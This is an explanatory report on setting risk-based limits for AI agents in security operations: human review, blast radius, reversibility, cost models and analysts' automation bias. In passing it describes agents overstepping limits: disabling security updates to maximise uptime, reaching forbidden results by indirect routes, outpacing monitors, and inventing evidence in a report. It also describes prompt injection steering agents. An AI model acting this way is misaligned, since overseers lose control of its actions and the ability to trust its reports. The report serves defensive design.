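# Setting limits on autonomous AI action in cybersecurity operations according to risk

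## What AI systems do in security operations, and what an autonomy limit is

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Sensors on laptops, servers, mail systems and login services raise alerts, and analysts work out which alerts point to a real attack and what to do about it. AI systems built on large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and can call other software, now do part of this work. Many only read and advise, but others act by cutting a laptop off from the network, disabling an account or blocking traffic.

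An autonomy limit is a rule that sets how far an AI system may go with one kind of action before a person has to step in. A bank's security team might let its system search logs freely, require an analyst's approval before it disables an account, and give it no means of erasing a server. Teams calibrate autonomy by setting each limit according to the harm that would follow if the system took the action wrongly, late or not at all.

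### One alert, from detection to recovery

SOCs have an alert called "impossible traveller" for when one account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have made the trip in the time between. Someone may have stolen a password, or the employee may just have switched on a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

The first step is detection, in which software compares the login with the account's usual behaviour and raises the alert when they differ. Statistical models simpler than an LLM can do this. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, list anomaly detection and analysis of user behaviour among the defensive uses of AI.

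Then someone has to triage the alert, which means deciding whether it deserves a closer look. Some organisations already use LLMs for this. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees reported that it had deployed an LLM application to triage impossible-traveller alerts. It is less clear how well such systems perform. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a small trial that compared an LLM with fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. Neither raised a false alarm, but the rules caught 75% of the attacks and the LLM caught all of them, while simulated triage time fell from 7.5 to 6 minutes. With only six alerts, 75% must mean three attacks out of four, so the LLM caught just one more than the rules. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) sets a harder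 test with its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, in which each system starts from a single alert and has to search a live SIEM (the store in which an organisation collects its security logs) for evidence. That paper still describes reliable first-line triage by LLM agents as largely unexplored.

Investigation takes up much of an analyst's time. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the consultancy Dariel, told IT-Online that pulling logs from several tools and checking addresses against lists of known attackers can take most of an hour before any judgement begins. An AI system can do much of this gathering and hand over a summary with the evidence attached. For the impossible traveller, it might check whether the second address belongs to the company's own VPN and what the account did after logging in. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) tests such a workflow, in which several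 LLMs query the logs and put the alert in context. The LLMs have some freedom to choose their next step within a defined pipeline. Analysts also use LLMs less formally. One practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* gave a model the manual and log file for an unfamiliar wireless controller and asked it to interpret the log.

Containment is the first step that changes anything on the organisation's systems. If the password was stolen, the team will want to end the intruder's session and disable the account, and may isolate the employee's laptop. According to Slankamenac, a narrow step, such as isolating one laptop or blocking a known malicious domain, takes seconds when the evidence is clear. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre foresees AI running several playbooks (response procedures written in advance) across simultaneous incidents,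 with people overseeing the high-impact decisions. For uncertain cases, the agency expects AI to propose the containment step and a human responder to review it.

Recovery restores the employee's account and returns any infected machine to a trusted state. Megas and colleagues note that AI can help rank which systems to restore first. It can also compare a restored system with a known good baseline. Restoring from a backup carries some risk because it overwrites whatever is on the system now. The Australian agency therefore asks for human approval before a system restoration or data rollback, even where AI triggers the rest of the recovery procedure.

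Some teams are experimenting with agents that handle more than one of these steps. Megas and colleagues describe groups of agents that together identify and act against attacks while checking one another's work.

### Why agents make limits harder to write

Security software acted without human approval long before LLMs. A firewall blocks traffic that matches its rules, and orchestration tools have run playbooks for years. The person who writes a playbook specifies every branch, such as ending the session if the login comes from a listed country and the account has no travel record. A reviewer can therefore read the playbook and know everything it will do. Even a bad rule will fail in the same way each time. But a predefined procedure doesn't adapt to whatever the investigation has left unresolved, as *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* points out.

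An agent, by contrast, gets a goal and chooses the steps. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes agentic AI as systems that pursue underspecified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. Underspecified objectives make these systems useful but also cause problems. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they cause reboots. The agent would be following its instruction exactly, so to prevent this, whoever wrote its limits would have had to think of updates in advance.

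Testing is less useful for an agent than for a playbook, because an agent can act differently when given the same prompt twice. Permission checks can also fail. Many systems check a program's permissions only once, when it starts, but an agent's situation changes as it works. The agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a permission that is out of date.

Attackers can also steer an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, tickets and logs it reads, which is called prompt injection. Such instructions can't stop a playbook from comparing two login times.

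Even a clear prohibition can fail to prevent what it forbids. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that write and run software, points out that an agent may be unable to delete a snapshot directly but still have an indirect way to get the same result. A list of banned steps will tend to miss such paths, so a limit has to apply to what the agent can reach and hold at the moment a command runs.

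### Where the person stands

Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes three levels of human involvement distinguished by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human review.

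On-the-loop supervision is a middle level of control, but it often can't stop fast actions. A system can isolate a laptop before the person watching has finished reading the alert, and the Australian-led guidance warns that agents can outpace human monitoring altogether. The person can then only reverse the action, so this supervision protects an organisation only as far as the action is reversible.

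With in-the-loop approval, an attack continues while the request waits for review. This approach also depends on reviewers noticing bad requests, which they do inconsistently.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues for moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person draws up an "action envelope" beforehand, which sets out the kinds of action the machine can carry out quickly without asking, and the limits on them. The machine acts within the envelope, and people audit its actions afterwards. Any action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it. A person therefore still decides what the machine may do, even where nobody reviews the individual action. The attraction is that they can decide without the pressure of an incident, though they must also do so without knowing its details, which is the idea's weakness.

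### Authority and autonomy

A system's authority is what it may do, including which accounts it can use and which commands its credentials allow. Its autonomy is how independently it may do those things. People confuse the two, which can have serious consequences.

An agent that asks before every step but holds an administrator's credentials has low autonomy and broad authority. If an attacker hijacks it or it misreads its instructions, it may stop asking, and its credentials will still work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a database incident in which two systems accepted the same credential, so the agent holding it could reach both the primary data and the recovery data. A warning in the prompt would not have reduced that access. The case is a practitioner's own account, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

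Slankamenac concludes that an agent will probably comply if its prompt forbids disabling a privileged account without approval, but that if the restriction really matters, the agent shouldn't have permission to disable one unless an approval step is built into the workflow.

The reverse combination, high autonomy with little authority, is much safer but still carries risk. In the *Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* trial, a control layer confined the triage agent to read-only actions, but the agent still decided whether to escalate or close each alert. An agent that wrongly closes an alert lets an intruder continue, even though it hasn't changed any production system.

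### What makes one action riskier than another

Whether an AI system should take an action on its own depends mostly on how likely the action is to be a mistake, how much it affects, how easily someone can undo it, how important the affected system is, and how much harm waiting would cause.

Mistakes here are mostly false positives, harmless activity that the system flags as an attack. Slankamenac suggests that an organisation's leaders might accept a false positive rate of one or two per cent of automatic actions, with somebody reversing the mistakes by hand. His figure is an illustration, not a measurement. At that rate, an organisation that isolated 500 laptops a year would wrongly cut off five to ten employees. Whether that is tolerable depends on the other four properties.

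*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines blast radius as everything that one mistake or compromise can touch before somebody has to authorise anything further. An agent's credentials and network routes determine its overall blast radius, in which the NCSC includes login keys and open sessions. A single action also has a blast radius, which software can estimate. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), on running large networks, describes a system that works out which services and customers depend on a device before touching it. The system also confirms that spare equipment can carry the load and checks whether other work in progress would compound the damage. Above a set threshold, it blocks the action and calls a person.

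An action's reversibility is separate from its reach. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes a SOC agent that may carry out only reversible actions alone, such as isolating an email or cutting off a session, and needs a person's authorisation for irreversible ones, such as wiping data or destroying a credential. The agent must also attach an undo script to every proposal. The design adds a simulation of the network for rehearsing each action, because even a reversible action can cause wide disruption. In one of the paper's examples, quarantining the only working DNS server (the machine that translates names into network addresses) is easy to undo but could stop most of the company from working in the meantime.

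The table runs roughly from the least to the most drastic of the common actions. Details vary between products.

| Action | Effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | None on the systems searched | Nothing to undo |
| Close an alert as harmless | Analysts stop looking at it | Reopen it; a real attacker has gained time |
| Quarantine an email | The recipient cannot read it | Release it |
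| End a login session | Logs out the user or the intruder | Log in again; unsaved work may be gone |
| Block a domain | Staff and software cannot reach it | Remove the rule |
| Isolate a laptop | One person loses the network | Reconnect it |
| Disable an account | Stops its owner and any software that runs under it | Re-enable it and restart whatever failed |
| Destroy a credential | Everything that relied on it loses access | No undo; issue a new one and install it everywhere |
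| Roll back data | Overwrites the current version | Only from a copy made just beforehand |
| Wipe a server | Erases data, software and traces of the attack | No undo; rebuild, and restore what the backups hold |

Undoing an action restores the system but does not reverse the consequences of the disruption. If a server is disconnected and a factory stops for three hours, reconnecting the server does not recover the lost output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore calls for reversal "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate", which will be much shorter for a payment system than for a training laptop.

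One can try to put reach and reversibility into a single number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which deals with faults in IT services and not with attacks, does so with this formula:

$$RC = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\max}}(1 - r)$$

Here *B* is the action's blast radius, *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered for the same incident, and *r* runs from 0 (no way back) to 1 (fully reversible). If the resulting rollback confidence reaches a threshold, the system acts by itself; otherwise a person reviews the action. The values of *r* come from 30 hand-labelled recovery records, with 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart. If each of these actions had half the maximum blast radius, the configuration rollback would score 0.95 and the restart 0.55. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would roll back the configuration by itself, but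 a person would have to review the restart.

The formula measures an action's reach relative to the other candidates, so an irreversible action (*r* = 0) scores 0.95 if some alternative would reach twenty times further. A bad action can therefore look safe because a much worse one is on the list. The formula also has no term for the harm that waiting can cause, and it can account for a system's importance only through *B*. Both limitations matter in security work.

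### The risk of the attack and the risk of the response

Security tools commonly label alerts by severity, but a "high risk" label isn't enough to decide how much autonomy an AI system should have. The label may mean that the attack is severe, which is a reason to act faster because each minute of delay lets it spread, or that the affected machine is critical, which is a reason to act more slowly because a mistaken shutdown would do more harm.

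The two risks often favor the same decision. If ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files for extortion) appears on a receptionist's laptop, the attack is dangerous and isolating the laptop disrupts little, so there's a good case for letting the system act at once. If a faint anomaly appears on a hospital's patient-record server, the threat is less clear and isolating the server could disrupt care, so a person should look first.

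Deciding whether to act is hardest when there is strong evidence of an attack on a system the organisation can't do without. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a mistaken response can cause as much disruption as the attack it was meant to stop, especially where the systems run industrial equipment, medical care or public services. Attackers have less reason to worry about disruption because the systems they break belong to someone else. Dave Chismon of the NCSC says in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* that defenders who simply copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking things.

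Sometimes a narrower action avoids the conflict. Ending the intruder's session on the patient-record server may stop the attack for now without taking the records offline, giving the team a little more time to decide whether to isolate the server. When no narrower action will work, someone has to weigh letting the attack spread for minutes against causing an outage of hours, and security specialists can't do that alone. As Slankamenac says, an organisation's leaders have to state which processes must not be interrupted and which ones an agent can act on immediately.

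## A suspected ransomware attack: what delay and error cost

Before they encrypt anything, ransomware intruders usually get into one machine, take over accounts with wider access, move to other machines and often copy data so that they can threaten to publish it. The *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) from the security company Huntress includes a timeline of an attack on one of the company's customers on 25 November 2025. At 10:33 someone logged in as "Administrator", and six minutes later someone logged in to the same account from another address. The next entry is at 12:31, when Microsoft's Defender antivirus detected ransomware running. Several Defender alerts together triggered an investigation led by people with help from AI, and Huntress isolated the affected machines en masse.

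An AI system with permission to isolate machines could have acted at 12:31, or possibly on the logins two hours earlier, when the evidence was much weaker. Whether a team should give it that permission depends on how much an intruder can do while a person reviews the alert, and on how much harm isolating a machine by mistake would do.

### How fast intruders move

The newest figures come from companies that sell protection against attacks, which have a commercial reason to stress speed. Each company counts only the cases it sees, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, cautions readers to interpret the statistics with that in mind. CrowdStrike (2026) draws on what its threat hunters and analysts observed in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto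 Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) gives results from more than 750 major cases that Palo Alto Networks handled between October 2024 and September 2025.

The other two companies see more of the smaller victims. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Huntress (2026) draws on data from the more than 230,000 organisations it protects.

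| From first access to | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A second criminal group having access | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant |
| Another machine on the network | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Data theft | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter of intrusions | Palo Alto Networks, in KBI.Media |
| An attempt on Active Directory, the Windows system that manages accounts and permissions | Median 3.4 hours | Sophos |
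| Ransomware fully deployed | Average 20 hours | Huntress |

These times don't add up to the course of a typical attack, because they come from different victims and mix averages with medians.

The 22 seconds is the time it takes a group that specialises in breaking into networks to pass its access to a second group, which steals or encrypts the data. In 2022 that hand-off took a median of more than eight hours. By 2025, according to Mandiant, the first group was often installing the second group's malware or hidden connections during the initial infection, so the second group had access almost at once. It could still wait as long as it liked before using that access, so the figure doesn't measure how soon encryption starts. But a routine malware alert on one laptop may be the last warning before a much more capable group arrives, and Mandiant advises cleaning up while the intrusion is still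 confined to a single machine.

Attackers are getting faster at some stages of an intrusion, but not all. CrowdStrike reports that they moved from first access to another machine ("breakout time") 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In the Palo Alto Networks cases, the fastest quarter of intrusions had needed 285 minutes to reach data theft a year earlier. Yet the average time to ransomware at Huntress's customers rose from 17 to 20 hours, which the company attributes to attackers spending longer on finding and copying valuable data. These findings are compatible, since an intruder can spread within half an hour and encrypt the next day.

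Times also varied widely around the 20-hour average. Huntress found that in a quarter of the incidents involving a remote access trojan (malware that lets an intruder control a machine remotely), ransomware activity began within an hour of the trojan's installation. Attackers who misused ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support tool, typically took 18 to 32 hours.

Some attackers can steal data without moving to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data from online business applications in under five minutes. A team that planned around the 29-minute average would respond far too late to prevent the theft.

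Faster approval also doesn't help when there is no alert to act on. In 44% of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers.

### How long people take

Figures for human response times are weaker. The most detailed come from *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners by Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs. Respondents reported medians of 23 minutes between an alert firing and an analyst picking it up, and about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. The averages were higher, at 55 and 75 minutes, because some teams are much slower than the rest. All of these figures are respondents' estimates rather than times taken from logs.

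Kohgadai compares the investigation times with CrowdStrike's breakout time of 29 minutes and concludes that many teams are too slow. The conclusion has some merit, but breakout time is measured from the intruder's first access, while pickup time is measured from the alert, which may come much later. Analysts presumably also open ransomware alerts before routine ones, so the survey's medians may overstate the delay in the cases that matter most.

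AI already shortens investigations: 72% of respondents who used it reported saving at least a quarter of the time. Waiting for a person to act on a request makes up a growing share of the time that remains. Slankamenac told IT-Online that early detection achieves very little if the response still has to wait for manual approval. Kohgadai's survey does not measure approval time separately, so the 23-minute pickup time is the nearest available estimate of how long a request might go unread.

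An alert can wait much longer at night. Sophos found that attackers deployed 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. In AirMDR's *The Lean Security Team Index* (2026), another vendor's survey, 77% of 141 IT and security leaders said their teams triaged new alerts within an hour, but only half had an outside provider that would respond at 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

### Comparing the cost of acting and waiting

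Suppose an AI system has found what looks like ransomware on a machine. It can isolate the machine at once or ask a person first. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real and *C* the cost of isolating the machine by mistake. Acting at once costs *C* if the alert is false and, for this comparison, nothing if it is real. Its expected cost is

$$(1-p)C$$

Waiting is more complicated. If the attack is real, it continues for the *d* minutes that approval takes and does damage worth λ (lambda) in each of them. If the alert is false, the reviewer stops a share *h* of the wrong actions, while the remaining share, 1 − *h*, goes ahead and costs *C*. The review also has a cost of its own, *r*, which is mostly staff time. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

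$$p\lambda d + (1-p)(1-h)C + r$$

The middle term is the cost of mistakes that the reviewer would miss. The organisation bears that cost under either policy, so it can be subtracted from both sides. Acting at once is then cheaper when

$$(1-p)hC < p\lambda d + r$$

The left side is the damage a reviewer can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss caused by the review itself. The value of *h* depends on how well analysts catch an AI system's mistakes. If they caught none, *h* would be zero and waiting could only add to the losses.

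This example uses invented figures to show how the comparison works. The alert has a 90% chance of being real (*p* = 0.9), reviewers stop 80% of wrong actions (*h* = 0.8), and approval takes 20 minutes (*d* = 20), close to the median pickup time above. The example ignores the cost of the review itself (*r* = 0).

| Machine | Cost of a mistake (*C*) | Loss per minute (λ) | Damage review prevents | Price of review | Cheaper choice |
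|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $500 | $200 | $40 | $3,600 | Act |
| Payment server | $2,000,000 | $200 | $160,000 | $3,600 | Wait |
| Payment server, faster attack | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $160,000 | $360,000 | Act |

The evidence of an attack is equally strong in all three rows. The laptop and the server differ because a mistake on the server costs 4,000 times as much. In the last row, the attack does a hundred times more damage per minute, so it is worth risking even a very expensive mistake.

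A team can also find the limit by solving the formula for *C*. With λ at $200 and the other figures unchanged, the two sides are equal when *C* is $45,000. The system could take any action alone if a mistake would cost less than that, and would have to ask about the rest.

The limit depends on how long an alert waits for review. If nobody will look at it for eight hours, the break-even point rises to $1.08 million, so a limit that suits a staffed office on a weekday would be far too strict for the same office at night. Faster review lowers the break-even point, and for the payment server under the faster attack, waiting would become cheaper if someone could answer in less than about nine minutes. An organisation that doesn't trust its AI system with that server could pay for an on-call analyst instead.

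Teams already draw similar distinctions, though probably few do the arithmetic. In Kohgadai's survey, 44% let AI recommend actions for a person to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% also let it carry out medium-risk ones. The remaining 13% limited it to read-only triage. Nobody gave it full autonomy without supervision.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Reviewers also reject correct actions. An analyst may mistake real ransomware for a backup job and tell the system to leave the machine alone, so the attack continues long after the review ends. If reviewers wrongly reject a share *m* of correct actions, and each of these rejections causes a further loss *L*, waiting costs an extra *pmL*. If *m* is 5%, acting without waiting becomes the better choice for the payment server under the slower attack once *L* exceeds about $3.5 million. A business that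 depends on its payment system could plausibly lose that much.

The loss per minute is also difficult to estimate. A crude method is to spread the loss from an attack over the time the attack takes. Sophos (2026), in a separate report on ransomware, gives a median ransom demand of $698,000. Spread over Huntress's average of 20 hours, that is about $580 a minute. The actual loss may be lower or higher, because only 48% of the organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, and an outage can cost far more than the ransom. The damage also accumulates unevenly. A 20-minute delay soon after the first login may do no harm, whereas the same delay just before encryption begins may lose the company most of its files. λ should therefore rise as an investigation finds later stages of an attack, and a system that has detected files being encrypted has a much stronger case for acting than one that has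 detected an odd login.

Few organisations will have good values for *p* and *C*. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years, and objects that it measures "volume, not value". An incident count does not show what a mistaken isolation cost. For *p*, a product such as Microsoft Defender may supply a confidence score, but a score of 90 is only useful here if about 90% of the alerts that receive it are real. A team can start by comparing the AI system's verdicts with those of experienced analysts. In Kohgadai's survey, 30% of AI users said the two agreed at least 90% of the time, and 22% put agreement between 50% and 69%. Analysts can be wrong too, so agreement with them is only a rough substitute for accuracy.

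Poor estimates matter less for some machines than for others. With the invented figures, isolating the laptop is cheaper whenever the alert has more than about a 9% chance of being real, so a rough estimate of *p* is enough. For the payment server under the slower attack, the chance would have to exceed 99.75%, and it's hard to see how a team could establish such a figure from its own alerts. A person should probably make that decision, whatever score the software gives. If the team is unsure of λ, it can judge whether λ is above or below the break-even value, which is about $8,900 a minute for the server. That is easier than estimating λ itself.

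The 9% threshold also exposes a weakness in the formula. A system that isolated every laptop above it could be wrong about ten times out of eleven, and employees would soon demand that it be switched off. Slankamenac suggested that leaders might tolerate one or two wrong actions in a hundred, a far stricter standard. The simplest explanation for the difference is that *C* is not a fixed $500. One wrong isolation is a nuisance, but after the tenth in a month people stop reporting problems and look for ways around the security software. A team could reasonably demand much stronger evidence than the formula requires, provided it recognises that it will respond more slowly to some real attacks.

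Review also takes time that an analyst could spend investigating something else. Kohgadai's respondents left an average of 28% of their alerts uninvestigated, and 60% said that at least one alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. Sending every laptop isolation for approval would leave less time for those alerts, so *r* should include a share of what the team misses.

### When one mistake repeats across the company

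The comparison so far has covered one machine at a time. Suppose a vendor ships a faulty detection rule that mistakes a common office program for ransomware, and the rule fires on 2,000 laptops within a minute. Each isolation, judged separately, easily passes the test at $40 against $3,600, so the system would isolate all 2,000 laptops and shut the company down.

All 2,000 alerts have the same cause, so if one is false they all are. Losing many laptops at once also costs more than losing the same number separately. A colleague can cover for one employee who loses their laptop for an hour, but if everyone loses theirs, work stops, and the IT staff who would reconnect the machines may have lost theirs too. Two thousand separate mistakes at $500 each would cost $1 million, but a single mistake affecting all 2,000 laptops might cost $3 million.

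It makes more sense to treat the whole batch as a single action. If there is a 10% chance that the alerts are false and reviewers catch 80% of mistakes, review would prevent an expected $240,000 of damage. One person can judge the whole batch by looking at a few machines, so the cost of review doesn't grow with the number of laptops. If the suspected attack does $200 of damage a minute in total, a 20-minute wait has an expected cost of $3,600, so waiting is clearly better.

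An AI system can't always tell at the first alert that another 1,999 will follow, so it needs a cap on the number of actions it may take in an hour. With a cap of 20 isolations, a faulty rule could do about $10,000 of damage in an hour before a person had to decide whether to continue. The cap is useful against unfamiliar errors because nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. It also limits the harm if an attacker uses prompt injection to make the system isolate healthy machines.

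Caps have a serious drawback, however, because real ransomware can also appear on many machines at once. The attack in Huntress's timeline ended in mass isolation, which a strict cap could have prevented. In the example of the 2,000 laptops, immediately isolating all of them is the cheaper choice if the attack does more than about $13,300 of damage a minute, as an attack encrypting machines across the whole company might well do. An intruder who knew about the cap might also use it up with decoys before starting the real attack.

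For these reasons the system should call a person urgently when it reaches the cap, and that person needs the authority to lift it within minutes, including at night. A team could also give each detection rule its own allowance, so that a faulty rule, or a run of decoys that set off the same rule, would use up only that rule's allowance. The team would still need an overall cap in case several rules failed together.

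### Taking a smaller step first

The hardest case in the earlier table is the payment server under the faster attack, where acting at once is cheaper but a mistake would cost $2 million. The system may have a less drastic option. If the server is sending data to an unfamiliar address, for example, the system could block only that connection. The server would keep running, and anyone could remove the block in a moment. If the address turned out to belong to a legitimate supplier, the mistake might cost $2,000 in delayed orders.

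With *C* at $2,000, review would be expected to prevent only $160 of damage, so the system should block the connection immediately. If the block reduces the damage from $20,000 to $5,000 a minute, waiting 20 minutes for a person to decide whether to fully isolate the server costs $90,000 instead of $360,000. That is less than the $160,000 of damage that this review would be expected to prevent, so it's now cheaper to wait.

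All of this depends on the block working. Mandiant reports that criminals now set up tunnels and backdoors during the first infection, so losing one way in may have little effect on an intruder who has several. Blocking traffic from a server also doesn't stop a thief who is using a stolen account to copy files from an online application. In that case, ending the session would be the better small step. The system should therefore check within a minute or two whether the suspicious activity has fallen. If it hasn't, the loss is still running at $20,000 a minute, and the case for isolating the server at once is as strong as before.

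## How well analysts catch an AI system's mistakes

The best evidence on how often reviewers notice an AI system's mistakes comes from Microsoft, which sells an agent that sorts the suspicious emails employees report to their security team. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 security analysts from outside the company each classify 25 reported emails as malicious or not. Bono works for Microsoft, though some of the results cast doubt on human review.

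### An experiment with planted mistakes

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email with a short explanation, and the emails it had classified as malicious came first. The other 59 got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI system had set it.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the study's collection correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. Bono changed the verdict on one phishing email to "not malicious" and on one harmless email to "malicious", and supplied an explanation to match each. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" ones were correct.

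| Agent's verdict | Analysts who were right, with the verdict | Analysts who were right, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 46% | 52% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 54% | 83% |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, but the other two could easily be due to chance. Of the analysts who had seen a wrong "not malicious" verdict, 46% missed the phishing emails, compared with 17% of the control group.

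A wrong "malicious" verdict is more relevant to containment, since it could lead a system to isolate a healthy machine. Analysts caught 46% of these, well below the 80% assumed for *h* in the earlier cost comparison. The control group did only slightly better on the same emails, so the agent's advice was probably not the main reason for the low rate. The emails presumably looked suspicious even without it.

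Advice still helped overall. Applying each group's rates to the mix of emails in the queue, we estimate that analysts with the verdicts would classify about 21 of the 25 correctly, compared with 17 for the control group. But nearly all of that gain came from harmless emails, as both groups missed about one of the five phishing emails.

The analysts with advice took about 50 minutes over the whole queue and the control group about 57, a difference that could also be due to chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but nobody could read 25 emails in 50 seconds.) Analysts with advice spent longer than the control group on each malicious email (2.8 minutes versus 1.9) and less time on each harmless one (1.8 minutes versus 2.4).

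Bono concludes that analysts needn't review the emails the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. The product already works this way, but the conclusion seems too quick, since analysts with advice still caught 54% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts. Reviewing 20 "not malicious" verdicts took them about 36 minutes and caught roughly half an attack on average, so each extra attack caught took a little over an hour of work. Some organisations would gladly spend that time, but others would not, particularly if the agent is as accurate on their own mail as it was on the original 93 emails, where the extra review would have caught nothing.

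The experiment is a limited guide to how well analysts would review containment requests. Sorting emails is easier to undo than disconnecting a server, and analysts might check more carefully if they know that approving a request could stop a factory. But the analysts in the experiment were using the agent for the first time, for under an hour, and were competing for bonuses based on accuracy and speed. An analyst in the third month of approving requests may well be less careful.

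### Automation bias

The extra misses are an example of automation bias, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on a wrong recommendation. Bono found strong evidence that analysts made the first error, but no clear evidence that they acted on bad recommendations they would otherwise have rejected.

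The size of the bias depends on the measure. *From Text to Trust* (2025) uses a common one called overreliance, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow. By that measure, Bono's analysts did worse on wrong "malicious" verdicts (54%) than on wrong "not malicious" ones (46%). But people make some of the same mistakes unaided. Subtracting the control group's errors leaves 6 percentage points for wrong "malicious" verdicts and 29 for wrong "not malicious" ones, which reverses the order. A security team that counts only how often its analysts approve bad requests will therefore blame the AI system for some errors the analysts would have made alone.

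Some experiments find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did work in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while correct advice led them to fix an error in 29. The 7% isn't comparable with Bono's figures, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

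*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested people with less experience, none of them professional analysts. In the study, 34 volunteers classified emails and 24 people with a computing background looked for intrusions in network data. Participants worked without help either first or last, and with a chatbot the rest of the time. Sessions lasted about 30 minutes for email and 60 for intrusions. Participants found 75% of the intrusions with the chatbot and 59% without it, and the share of phishing emails they caught rose from 91% to 94% with its help. Across both tasks, correct advice led people to fix 28 wrong answers, while wrong advice led them to abandon 8 right ones. They also ignored correct advice 14 times.

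Participants in the email task were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice when it sounded certain, whether or not it was right. The odds of following definite advice were nearly five times as high (regression coefficient 1.57). The chatbots ran on Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now old, but newer models can sound certain too. A team could at least make its system express doubt when the evidence is weak.

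### What the records of working SOCs can show

Experiments last an hour, whereas *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts most often wanted help understanding a command (31% of queries) or writing and editing text (22%). They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. The researchers infer that analysts prefer to gather evidence and decide for themselves.

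That is encouraging, but an analyst can adopt a mistake without asking for a verdict. If GPT-4 explained a malicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst might close the alert, and the log would show only a short, apparently successful conversation. Singh and colleagues had no data on whether the answers or the investigations were accurate. The few errors that can be identified from the log are ones that analysts noticed. One analyst, for example, received two wrong answers in a row and stopped using the tool. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that took part in the research, plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' own accounts of their work.

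*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's draft reports with the reports analysts finally filed. Two of the researchers worked in a university's SOC for 14 months and built the agent, which investigated alerts using read-only tools. Six of the more experienced analysts then used it on 108 tickets. They kept at least some of the agent's draft text in 98 tickets and agreed with its verdict in 72.

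The analysts readily disagreed with the agent when its verdict was "malicious" or "uncertain". They closed 26 of its 40 "uncertain" verdicts as benign, often because they had information the agent lacked, such as that students commonly run a certain kind of network tunnel. They also rejected 8 of its 30 "malicious" verdicts. In one case, the agent had mistaken malware mentioned in the alert's reference notes for malware on the machine.

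But the published counts imply that the analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "benign" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets, and the analysts in Bono's study tended to miss wrong verdicts of this kind. In another case, the agent invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor the logs, and the analyst found out only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues rightly take this as a sign of vigilance, but analysts sent follow-up messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

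### Approval fatigue

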